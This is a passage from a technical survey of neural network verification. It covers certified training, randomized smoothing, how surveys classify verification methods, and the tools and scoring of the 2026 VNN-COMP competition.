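| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 34.24 / 20.79 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 32.38 / 20.71 |
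| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 39.80 / 30.45 |

Training networks to be provable greatly reduces their ordinary accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks easily exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, but the networks in the table reach about 80% at the smaller radius and 55% at the larger one.

At small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods. At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed since interval training, and part of the apparent progress in ordinary accuracy came from poor tuning of the older methods. For example, later papers had dropped the gradual change in κ, which Kaulen and colleagues found gave better trade-offs. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, retuned IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, slightly above MTL-IBP's 93.73%.

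Even these figures are somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the test results were almost always worse. They also trained each network only once during the search, which favours lucky runs. Repeating the training gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

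A newer approach tries to recover accuracy by distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. De Palma first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, because this gives better ordinary accuracy than training for provability. De Palma then trains a new network to minimise a CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. De Palma reports significant improvements over existing methods, and certified robustness well above the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses distillation.

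### Verification as the new bottleneck

Training for provability was supposed to make verification easy, but the best networks are now hard for complete verifiers again. The 2,994 timeouts among 60,000 runs described in the first section came from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues give these results for α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Benchmark | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
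|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

There are enough timeouts to affect conclusions about the networks. In the first row, the true share of images that are both correct and robust lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, which is within the wide network's range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network could therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. The ranges also overlap for the other two benchmarks, so none of these results shows which width is better.

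Ladner and colleagues conclude that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on provable networks. The competition included 60 properties of these six networks. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and found counterexamples to 11. SuperSimple, which combines an attack with bound propagation but does not split cases, also found counterexamples to 11 but proved none. These properties are harder than average because the selection deliberately included 18 on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out.

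Longer time limits matter less for comparing training methods. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours verifying those trained with SABR. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing the set of best trade-offs. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although they describe the saving as more than tenfold. They recommend training networks that can be verified quickly instead of using longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

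### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Another way to avoid a search is to limit how fast the network's output can change with its input. Zakrzewski computed a Lipschitz constant for an already trained network. A Lipschitz-bounded network instead has a known constant because of how its layers are built.

Researchers usually measure changes in these networks' inputs and outputs by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A linear layer can stretch a distance by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never stretches distances. The product of the layers' largest singular values therefore bounds how much the whole network can stretch a distance. In the small example, this value is √2 for both the first layer and the output layer, so y changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. The bound is exact here, because y = 2·x1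 on part of the square.

Since y = 0 at the centre, the bound proves y ≤ 2.5 up to a distance of 1.25. It doesn't cover the corners of the square, which are √2 ≈ 1.41 away.

If a classifier has Lipschitz constant 1, the difference between two of its scores changes by at most √2 times the distance the input moves. If the correct class leads by m, every input closer than m/√2 therefore gets the same classification. A lead of 1 gives a certified radius of about 0.71, and the calculation requires only one run of the network. Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues used such bounds in training in 2018.

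It is hard to keep a network's Lipschitz constant small without restricting too much which functions it can represent. For example, the function |x| has a constant of 1, and a two-layer network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each layer then has a constant of √2, so the layer-by-layer bound is 2. Scaling both layers down to a constant of 1 gives |x|/2, a different function. In 2019, Cem Anil and colleagues proposed activations that sort groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. With these, the first layer can compute x/√2 and −x/√2, the activation puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. The result is exactly |x|, and each layer has a constant of 1.

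According to De Palma, Lipschitz bounds work best for Euclidean distance. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed a different kind of neuron for distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate. It computes the largest absolute difference between an input and its weight, max |xᵢ − wᵢ|, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, the neuron's output cannot change by more than ε. Jovanović and colleagues note that these networks are also difficult to train.

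### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g without analysing the network's layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, 2019) defines g(x) as the class that f is most likely to return when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x.

Suppose f returns class c with probability p > ½ on noisy copies of x, and let d be the Euclidean distance that x moves. The aim is to find how large d can be before another class could become more likely.

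1. Among all classifiers that return c with probability p at x, consider the one for which this probability falls most after the move. It returns c at the points where noise around x is most likely relative to noise around the moved input.
2. For normal noise, this ratio depends only on the coordinate t along the direction of the move, measured from x. It decreases as t grows, so the worst classifier returns c exactly when t is at most some number k.
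3. At x, the probability of c is Φ(k/σ), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most s. Setting this equal to p gives k = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).
4. After the move, the probability is Φ((k − d)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This is above ½ as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f returns class c for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, the certified radius is about 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. Even if f returned c for all 100,000 copies, the radius at this confidence would be only about 1.9. More noise could allow a larger radius, but it makes the images harder for f to classify.

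The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, so the original network f may still have a counterexample very close to x. The 99.9% confidence refers to the sampled estimate of p. If that estimate is valid, g is robust to every change within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses. Across 10,000 images, a 0.1% chance of error for each one allows up to ten invalid estimates on average. Each prediction by g also requires many runs of f, and Jovanović and colleagues note that this extra computation makes smoothing unsuitable for some applications.

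Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size and with any activation function. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% for changes to the image with Euclidean length below 0.5.

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers only small changes to each colour value if all of them change at once. If each of d values changes by ε, the Euclidean distance is ε·√d. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the radius covers a change of only 0.0013 to each, or about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius covers about 2.3 steps.

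Other kinds of noise have the same problem. In 2020, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each of the d coordinates, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). This limit applies to distances measured by the p-norm, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p above 2. When distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the rate becomes 1/√d. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, Laplace noise gives a formula for the radius that doesn't depend on d.

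### Guarantees about sampled inputs

Conformal methods also use sampling, but they sample the inputs whose behaviour the user wants to predict. Suppose we draw 999 inputs at random from the square in the small example, compute y for each, and sort the results. The y of another input drawn from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the probability that it exceeds the 990th smallest of the 999 values is at most 1%. This argument uses no information about the network's layers.

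With inputs spread evenly over the square, the 990th value would typically be about 1.96, so the method would predict y ≤ 1.96 with 99% probability. This probabilistic prediction is correct because only about 1% of the square gives a larger y. A complete verifier given the property y ≤ 1.96 would return "violated", because y equals 2 at (1, 0).

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that mainly uses star sets, includes a conformal method for large networks. This method gives only probabilistic guarantees, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues note a year later.

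Such a guarantee can be useful for random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if the samples follow the same distribution as the disturbances the network meets in use. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for an input in the remaining 1%.

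## How surveys have classified the methods

The methods described so far overlap, and surveys have classified them in different ways. Some group them by the kind of answer a method gives, others by the mathematics it uses or how it represents the network. Two surveys can therefore describe the same tool accurately even though one classifies it as complete and the other as incomplete.

### Types of guarantee, 2018

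*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* covers 202 papers on verification, testing, adversarial attacks and interpretability. It starts from certification, in which a manufacturer must convince an authority such as the European Aviation Safety Agency that a product behaves correctly.

The survey names four kinds of core algorithm: constraint solving, exhaustive search, global optimisation and over-approximation. But it organises its discussion by the guarantee that each method provides. The small example shows the differences:

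| Guarantee | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The property holds or it doesn't | y ≤ 2.5 holds |
| One-sided | A valid lower or upper bound | The maximum of y is at most 3 |
| Converging | Lower and upper bounds that approach the true value | The maximum is between 2 and 3, and after two input splits between 2 and 2.4 |
| Statistical | A claim that holds with some probability | A random input gives y ≤ 1.96 with 99% probability |

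DeepGame, one of the converging methods, estimates the distance to the nearest counterexample by treating the search as a game in which one player chooses features of an image and the other changes them. One search algorithm lowers the upper bound on the distance while another raises the lower bound. The survey presents converging and statistical methods as the ones that could handle networks with millions of neurons, but they had other limits. DeepGO, for example, could handle large networks only if few input values were allowed to change.

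The statistical group mixes results of very different strength. It includes CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant by sampling gradients. The survey reports Ian Goodfellow's objection that CLEVER only approximates a lower bound on robustness, so its answer can be wrong. The group also includes Bastani and colleagues' measurements, which can overestimate robustness. Randomized smoothing would belong here too, but its chance of error has a known limit.

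The survey also distinguishes the "interval property", which requires every output to lie inside a given set, from "output reachability", which also requires the outputs to fill that set. In the small example, y always lies between 0 and 2.5 but doesn't fill that range, because it never exceeds 2. Methods that enlarge the output set, such as AI2, can prove only the interval property.

### The mathematics behind each method, 2019

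Liu and colleagues first released their survey in 2019 and published it in 2021. They sort methods by the three operations described in the first section, reachability, optimisation and search, which they combine into five groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reachability | AI2, exact polytopes |
| Primal optimisation | MIPVerify, Bastani and colleagues' method |
| Dual optimisation | Wong and Kolter's method |
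| Search and reachability | ReluVal, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DLV |
| Search and optimisation | Reluplex, Planet, Bunel and colleagues' branch and bound |

"Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" aims to show how the algorithms relate to each other mathematically. It rewrites the methods in one notation, provides short implementations in the programming language Julia, and compares them on the same problems. It leaves out binarised networks, training methods and rounding errors.

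These groups show how a method works, but not which methods give the same bounds. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Wong and Kolter's method all give −1 ≤ y ≤ 3 in the small example, yet they belong to three different groups. Fast-Lin counts as a search method because it uses binary search to find the largest radius it can certify. DeepZ is part of ERAN, a set of tools that Liu and colleagues list under reachability. They note that Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method solve the same dual problem, but their grouping doesn't show this.

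Liu and colleagues also describe every method in their survey as sound. That description doesn't fit Bastani and colleagues' original method, which can miss the closest counterexample.

### Tightness and scale, 2020

Li, Xie and Li (2020) take the viewpoint of computer security in *SoK*, whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in that field. They assume an attacker who knows the whole network and can change an input by less than ε, and ask which methods can guarantee that the attack fails. They later extended the survey to include work up to 2022.

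They divide methods first into complete and incomplete, then into deterministic and probabilistic, and then by the kind of network each method supports and by technique. They note that no method is yet both complete and probabilistic.

A probabilistic verifier in their sense must reject each non-robust input with a high probability, such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing meets this condition for the smoothed classifier, but the conformal method from the previous section doesn't. In the small example, with 999 random inputs, it would usually accept the false claim that y ≤ 1.98, because only about 0.5% of the square gives a larger y.

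Li and colleagues also rank techniques by tightness, using theory, published results and their own tests. From loosest to tightest, the ranking for deterministic incomplete methods is:

1. Lipschitz bounds for general networks
2. Interval arithmetic
3. Zonotopes
4. Backward substitution and duality
5. Linear programming with triangles
6. Semidefinite relaxations
7. Multi-neuron relaxations

The small example mostly follows this order. Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4, linear programming gives 3, the semidefinite relaxation gives about 2.41 and the joint relaxation gives 2. But the Lipschitz bound is tighter than its rank suggests. Since y is 0 at the centre and changes by at most twice the Euclidean distance, it is at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83 at the corners. Multiplying the layers' constants loosens the bound only a little in a network this small, but it loosens it much more in a deep one.

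Ranking whole groups also hides differences within them. Fast-Lin is in the group ranked above zonotopes, although Singh and colleagues found it exactly as precise as DeepZ, a zonotope method, on feed-forward ReLU networks.

Li and colleagues compare scale by listing the largest image dataset on which each technique had worked for an ε of at least 1/255. Complete methods had reached CIFAR-10, the faster relaxations had reached Tiny ImageNet, and only smoothing had reached ImageNet. The entry for complete methods is now out of date, since α,β-CROWN has verified Tiny ImageNet classifiers at ε = 1/255.

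### A textbook and a formal-methods survey, 2021 to 2022

Albarghouthi's textbook uses a much simpler division. One part covers constraint-based methods, which write the network as a system of constraints and solve it, and the other covers abstraction-based methods, which run the network on an infinite set of inputs at once. He notes that these are also called complete and approximate verification in the literature. The book is for senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students who may know nothing about deep learning or verification, and he refers readers who want a comprehensive survey to Liu and colleagues.

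This division is a good way to learn the two basic ideas, but it confuses a method's technique with its guarantee. A constraint-based method can be incomplete, as a linear program using the triangle relaxation is, and a complete verifier can use abstractions if it also splits the problem.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by classifying each method in several ways at once. Its scheme is based on model checking, an established way to check every state of a hardware or software system. In model checking, the user states a property, reduces the system to a problem that known techniques can handle, and chooses a way to reason about it.

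They classify 39 works by these steps. Three of their six reductions lead to optimisation problems: logical or linear constraints (SAT/LP), MILP, and quadratic constraints. The other three lead to reachability problems: layer-by-layer propagation, a finite set of points, and abstract interpretation. The five reasoning strategies are constraint solvers, mathematical optimisation (such as duality), interval arithmetic, linear approximation, and iterative refinement. A method can use several strategies.

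Meng and colleagues show the difference by applying the reductions to one network with two inputs and four ReLUs. The property holds, and DeepPoly can prove it, but interval arithmetic cannot.

Separating the reduction from the reasoning clarifies how some methods are related. For instance, MIPVerify shares the MILP reduction with the verifiers of Bunel and colleagues, but theirs also use linear approximation and refinement. Meng and colleagues get some details wrong, however, such as listing only constraint solving for MIPVerify, which begins with interval arithmetic.

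### Eight methods under five schemes

The table shows where each scheme places the same eight methods. Unmarked placements come from the surveys themselves. A dagger (†) marks a placement inferred from the scheme's definitions or from similar methods.

| Method | *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Albarghouthi | Meng and colleagues |
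|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Deterministic, SMT | Search and optimisation | Complete, extended simplex † | Constraint-based † | SAT/LP, with refinement |
| MIPVerify | Deterministic, MILP † | Primal optimisation | Complete, MILP † | Constraint-based † | MILP |
| AI2 | One-sided, abstract interpretation | Reachability | Incomplete, zonotopes † | Abstraction-based † | Abstract interpretation |
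| ReluVal | One-sided, interval analysis | Search and reachability | Complete, branch and bound † | Abstraction-based † | Layer-by-layer, with refinement |
| CROWN | One-sided, linear approximation | Search and reachability | Incomplete, backward substitution | Abstraction-based † | Layer-by-layer |
| PRIMA | One-sided † | Reachability † | Incomplete, multi-neuron | Abstraction-based † | Abstract interpretation, with refinement † |
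| β-CROWN | Deterministic † | Search and reachability † | Complete, branch and bound | Both † | Layer-by-layer, with refinement † |
| Randomized smoothing | Statistical † | None † | Incomplete, probabilistic | Neither † | None † |

The schemes agree most about MIPVerify and AI2, which each rely mainly on one technique. ReluVal is harder to place because it bounds the output with interval analysis and then splits the inputs if the bounds are too loose. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* classifies ReluVal by its bounds, which are one-sided. Liu and colleagues also consider the splitting but say that methods in ReluVal's group may be incomplete. Meng and colleagues count ReluVal among the methods that become complete through refinement. That claim is safe only for properties that hold with some margin, as with other methods that split inputs.

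### Where branch and bound belongs

Branch and bound is the hardest method to classify because it can use almost any bounding method. Bunel and colleagues argued that SMT and MILP verifiers are special cases of branch and bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* reports this argument in its section on MILP, and so places the general method under one of its special cases.

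Liu and colleagues place Bunel and colleagues' verifier under search and optimisation, but ReluVal, which also splits and bounds, under search and reachability. They list Lagrangian decomposition, a later method, under both dual optimisation and extensions of branch and bound. β-CROWN would be just as hard to classify, because it computes bounds by passing linear functions through the layers but uses optimisation to find its multipliers.

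Li and colleagues give branch and bound its own group among the complete methods, but their categories still overlap. They discuss GCP-CROWN both as a complete verifier and among the multi-neuron relaxations, which they classify as incomplete. It fits both categories because its relaxation is incomplete on its own but is used within a complete search.

Meng and colleagues treat branch and bound as a kind of refinement, a classification that fits this combination better. But they apply the term "branch and bound" too broadly when they trace its first use in the field to Pulina and Tacchella's NeVer, which did not divide the problem into separate cases.

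### What "complete" means in each survey

Surveys also define completeness differently. Li and colleagues allow a verifier only two answers, "verified" and "not verified", and call it complete if every "not verified" means that a counterexample exists. This leaves no separate answer for a search that runs out of time.

Meng and colleagues use a definition from program analysis, in which a complete method never raises a false alarm but may miss real violations. By this definition an adversarial attack is complete, since every counterexample it reports is genuine. Under most other definitions in the field, an attack isn't even a sound verifier. Their survey uses "sound and complete" for what other papers usually call "complete".

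They also write that Reluplex and Planet give up termination to stay sound and complete, while Liu and colleagues say that all the methods they survey terminate. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Reluplex always finishes eventually but may not do so within a reasonable time.

Their disagreement with Li and colleagues about semidefinite programming is more serious. Meng and colleagues write that interior-point solvers can handle the quadratic encoding with guarantees of soundness and completeness, but Li and colleagues classify semidefinite methods as incomplete. The small example supports Li and colleagues' classification. The quadratic conditions describe a ReLU exactly but are not convex, and the semidefinite relaxation that makes them solvable raises the bound on y from 2 to about 2.41.

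Every survey that discusses the guarantees of DLV, which searches a finite set of points, describes them differently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, whose first author also led the work on DLV, lists it among methods with converging bounds. Liu and colleagues say the original version is complete but is sound only if its steps are minimal. Meng and colleagues say that this type of reduction doesn't guarantee completeness and that even soundness is difficult to achieve.

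Whether a method counts as "complete" also depends on the type of network and how the program is run. Li and colleagues list complete methods only for feed-forward ReLU networks. A program that is complete for these networks can be incomplete if the network has smooth activations, or if the user turns off splitting or stops the search early.

Finally, the label assumes exact arithmetic. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* mentions several wrong answers from Reluplex that rounding errors may have caused, and Li and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit such errors in complete verifiers. None of the five schemes classifies methods by the arithmetic they use. Meng and colleagues discuss arithmetic but leave it out of their criteria because their survey focuses on verification methodology.

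### Different aims, different boundaries

Many of these differences arise because groups of researchers have different goals. Researchers in formal methods usually take the network as given and ask whether it has a certain property, so Liu and colleagues exclude methods that train a network to satisfy a property. Meng and colleagues assume that the verifier can see all the weights, and use only the parts of training papers that can check a stated property.

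Researchers in machine learning and security often want a classifier that resists attacks, and they can change the network to get one. Li and colleagues devote half of their taxonomy to training methods and match each type of training with suitable verifiers. They found that a network trained for one type of verifier often does badly with another. For example, a network trained for smoothing can classify noisy images well but have so many unstable neurons that it is hard to verify with branch and bound.

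Randomized smoothing fits this second aim much better than the first, because it can produce a classifier with a guarantee but cannot show whether the original network is safe. Surveys for people who certify products therefore have good reason to separate it from proofs about a fixed network, but it belongs in any survey for people who build robust classifiers.

The groups also judge usefulness differently. Li and colleagues compare certified accuracy and dataset size. Meng and colleagues focus more on whether engineers can use the tools, and complain that only 13 of the 39 works supported TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for building networks.

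### Describing a verifier by its features

A more precise description would give five separate features instead of one category:

- **Guarantee:** complete, incomplete or probabilistic, and whether it covers the original network, a smoothed classifier or random inputs.
- **Bounding method:** for example, intervals, linear functions, star sets or linear programs.
- **Splitting method:** inputs, neurons or nothing.
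- **Supported networks:** the layers and activations for which the guarantee holds.
- **Arithmetic:** exact numbers, floating point with limits on rounding errors, or ordinary floating point.

α,β-CROWN and NNV are a good test of this list because both can run in several ways. The table describes their main modes, and the last column shows what each method gives for y ≤ 2.5 in the small example:

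| Tool and mode | Guarantee | Bounds | Splits | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, full search | Complete | Linear functions with optimised slopes and multipliers | Neurons | ReLU | Holds |
| α,β-CROWN, no splitting | Incomplete | Linear functions with optimised slopes | None | ReLU and smooth activations | Unknown, since it proves only y ≤ 3 |
| NNV, exact star sets | Complete | Exact output set | Unstable neurons | ReLU | Holds |
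| NNV, enlarged star sets | Incomplete | Star sets that enclose each ReLU in a triangle | None | ReLU and smooth activations | Unknown, since it proves only y ≤ 3 |
| NNV, conformal | Probabilistic, for random inputs | Sampled outputs | None | Any | y ≤ 1.96 with 99% probability |

All five modes use ordinary floating point, so the guarantees of the first four hold only if rounding errors don't change the result.

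Neither tool can be described in a single row. NNV has three different guarantees, so a user who knows only that a result came from NNV cannot tell whether it is a proof. The features therefore describe a particular run of a tool better than the tool itself. They also show similarities that are not visible in the older categories, since both incomplete modes use the same upper line for each ReLU and stop at the same bound.

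The list still leaves out how a tool finds counterexamples. If a property is false, exact star sets give a counterexample directly, while α,β-CROWN also needs an attack or a search over concrete inputs. Two tools with the same five features can therefore differ in how many false properties they refute.

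## Measured comparison of tools, 2020 to 2026

Most published results about verifiers come from the people who built them, and few are directly comparable. When Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers, they allowed four hours per query on small control networks. Tjeng and colleagues gave MIPVerify 20 minutes per image on digit classifiers. Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on 100 images at values of ε they chose themselves.

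König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, writes that researchers often created benchmarks only to test their own method, and that it is often unclear how they chose the methods to compare it with. As a result, researchers claimed that several methods were the state of the art although nobody had compared those methods with each other.

### How the competition compares tools

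The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020, after a 2019 workshop that it describes as its foundation. Since 2021, all networks and specifications have used the standard file formats ONNX and VNN-LIB, respectively. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a machine with a graphics processor and 32 CPU cores, and the other three used one with 64 CPU cores and no graphics processor.

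A benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the organisers adjust it for each tool's startup time. In 2026, two benchmarks exceeded the six-hour total, at 15 and 11.5 hours.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. An answer that is correct with probability p therefore earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. Below that threshold, "unknown" scores better on average. Speed has earned no extra points since 2025, so all correct answers within the time limit score the same.

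The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, counting negative totals as zero, and add up the results. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, whatever its size. In 2026, one correct answer was worth 8.3 points on the smallest benchmark, which had 12 instances, but 0.09 on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers.

The penalty can change the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances but scored zero on that benchmark because of 86 penalised answers. If it had returned "unknown" in those cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

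A tool can still score well by guessing if its guesses are good enough. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, searches for the inputs that give the most extreme outputs, and reports "holds" without a proof if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Das says these answers are unsound. Yet 204 of them counted as correct in 2026, and SobolBox received only two penalties. It got full marks on two benchmarks.

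### The winners and their methods

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The tools behind it used to be more varied. König's list of tools that reached the top five in 2021 or 2022 includes Marabou, which grew out of SMT solving, and nnenum, which uses star sets. It also includes two more branch-and-bound verifiers that run on graphics processors, MN-BaB and BaDNB, and BaDNB came third in 2021.

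By 2025, the top three were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen and colleagues. PyRAT is an abstract interpreter from the French research institute CEA-List that combines zonotopes with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track in 2026, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances:

| Tool | Main approach | Place in 2025 | Score in 2026 | Benchmarks attempted | "Holds" | "Violated" |
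|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | 1 | 2344.0 | 24 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| vibecheck | Several relaxations, branch and bound | – | 2278.6 | 25 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 3 | 1813.6 | 24 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | Relaxations, learning from conflicts | 2 | 1725.5 | 22 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 | 1149.5 | 19 | 1,028 | 963 |
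| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 4 | 1055.5 | 13 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | Bound propagation, branch and bound | – | 1000.5 | 11 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | – | 984.5 | 21 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | Attack, bound propagation | – | 665.3 | 17 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | Abstract interpretation, branch and bound | – | 650.3 | 12 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6 | 489.3 | 13 | 683 | 695 |
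| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 7 | 450.8 | 11 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | Attack, intervals, input splitting | – | 0 | 18 | 254 | 0 |

The last two columns count only correct answers. The count of 25 for vibecheck is probably an error, since the track had only 24 benchmarks.

The top four tools all combine relaxations with splitting and ran on graphics processors. In 2025, PyRAT had still used a machine without one. NNV and nnenum, the two tools that rely mainly on star sets and took part in both years, came fifth and eleventh.

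Tools lose 100 points for every benchmark they don't attempt, so the ranking rewards supporting many kinds of network as well as solving hard problems. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent that handles only ReLU networks, attempted 11 benchmarks and came seventh. PyRAT finished more than 800 points ahead of Bright, but its lead came entirely from the other 13 benchmarks. On the 11 that Bright attempted, Bright scored 1000.5 and PyRAT scored 995.4.

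Scores from different years aren't comparable, because the benchmarks change and each score depends on that year's best tool. The collision-avoidance networks are a better measure of progress, because their properties haven't changed since 2017. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 instances within 116 seconds each, including every query on which Reluplex had timed out.

### A verifier written with an AI assistant

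Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that a language model writes from a programmer's instructions. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving and optimised slopes like those of α-CROWN. They describe only one part as possibly new, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

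The tool vibecheck scored within 3% of α,β-CROWN and had no penalties. The two tied for first on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of the 65-point gap came from one benchmark, on binarised networks that recognise traffic signs, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck found 22.

This is good evidence that people who know the field can now rebuild a leading verifier from published methods in a couple of months. It is much weaker evidence about anyone else, because Bak had already developed nnenum, had helped to organise the competition for years, and knew which methods worked. Wehbe and Bak didn't also write a version by hand over the same two months, so the result doesn't measure how much the assistant contributed. The only rough comparison is with nnenum, which the same university entered and which came eleventh, but it attempted about half as many benchmarks and ran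 without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck received no penalties, which means that no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 "holds" answers. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the code is sound on other networks. Vibecheck's results in the extended track are some evidence that it isn't limited to old problems. It scored 574 out of 600 on the track's six less popular benchmarks, four of which were new. Its weakest result there was on a new benchmark of collision-avoidance networks, where it solved 38 of 50 instances, compared with 50 for α,β-CROWN and 40 for PyRAT.

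### What a complete search adds

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that never splits a problem into cases. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of these solves the problem. α,β-CROWN starts from the same bounds, so comparing the two tools gives a rough measure of what a complete search adds.

SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. Nearly all of the difference is in the proofs. SuperSimple proved 27% as many properties as α,β-CROWN (544 against 1,982) but found 85% as many counterexamples.

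Part of this gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple solved no instances. On the 16 benchmarks where it solved at least one, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and proved 1,607 properties. A complete search therefore roughly tripled the number of proofs but added only 8% more counterexamples. The 8% figure depends heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which accounted for about two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples.

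The number of extra proofs varies widely:

| Benchmark | Proven by SuperSimple | Proven by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers (MalBeWare) | 120 | 121 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 21 | 25 |
| Sheared digits (dist-shift) | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 161 | 418 |
| Collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming (NN4Sys) | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
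| Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 139 |

On the malware classifiers, splitting added almost nothing, which suggests that this benchmark is too easy to tell good verifiers apart. The zeros in the last two rows are partly due to those benchmarks excluding every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. Without those two benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 41% as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of splitting, because α,β-CROWN also has cutting planes and a MILP solver, and it ran on a graphics processor, which SuperSimple did not use. A fairer test would turn off splitting in α,β-CROWN and change nothing else.

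Attacks find most counterexamples because they need only one bad input, and such inputs are usually easy to find. The exception is SoundnessBench, whose networks have counterexamples that are hidden from attacks. SuperSimple found none of these, and α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Does one verifier dominate?

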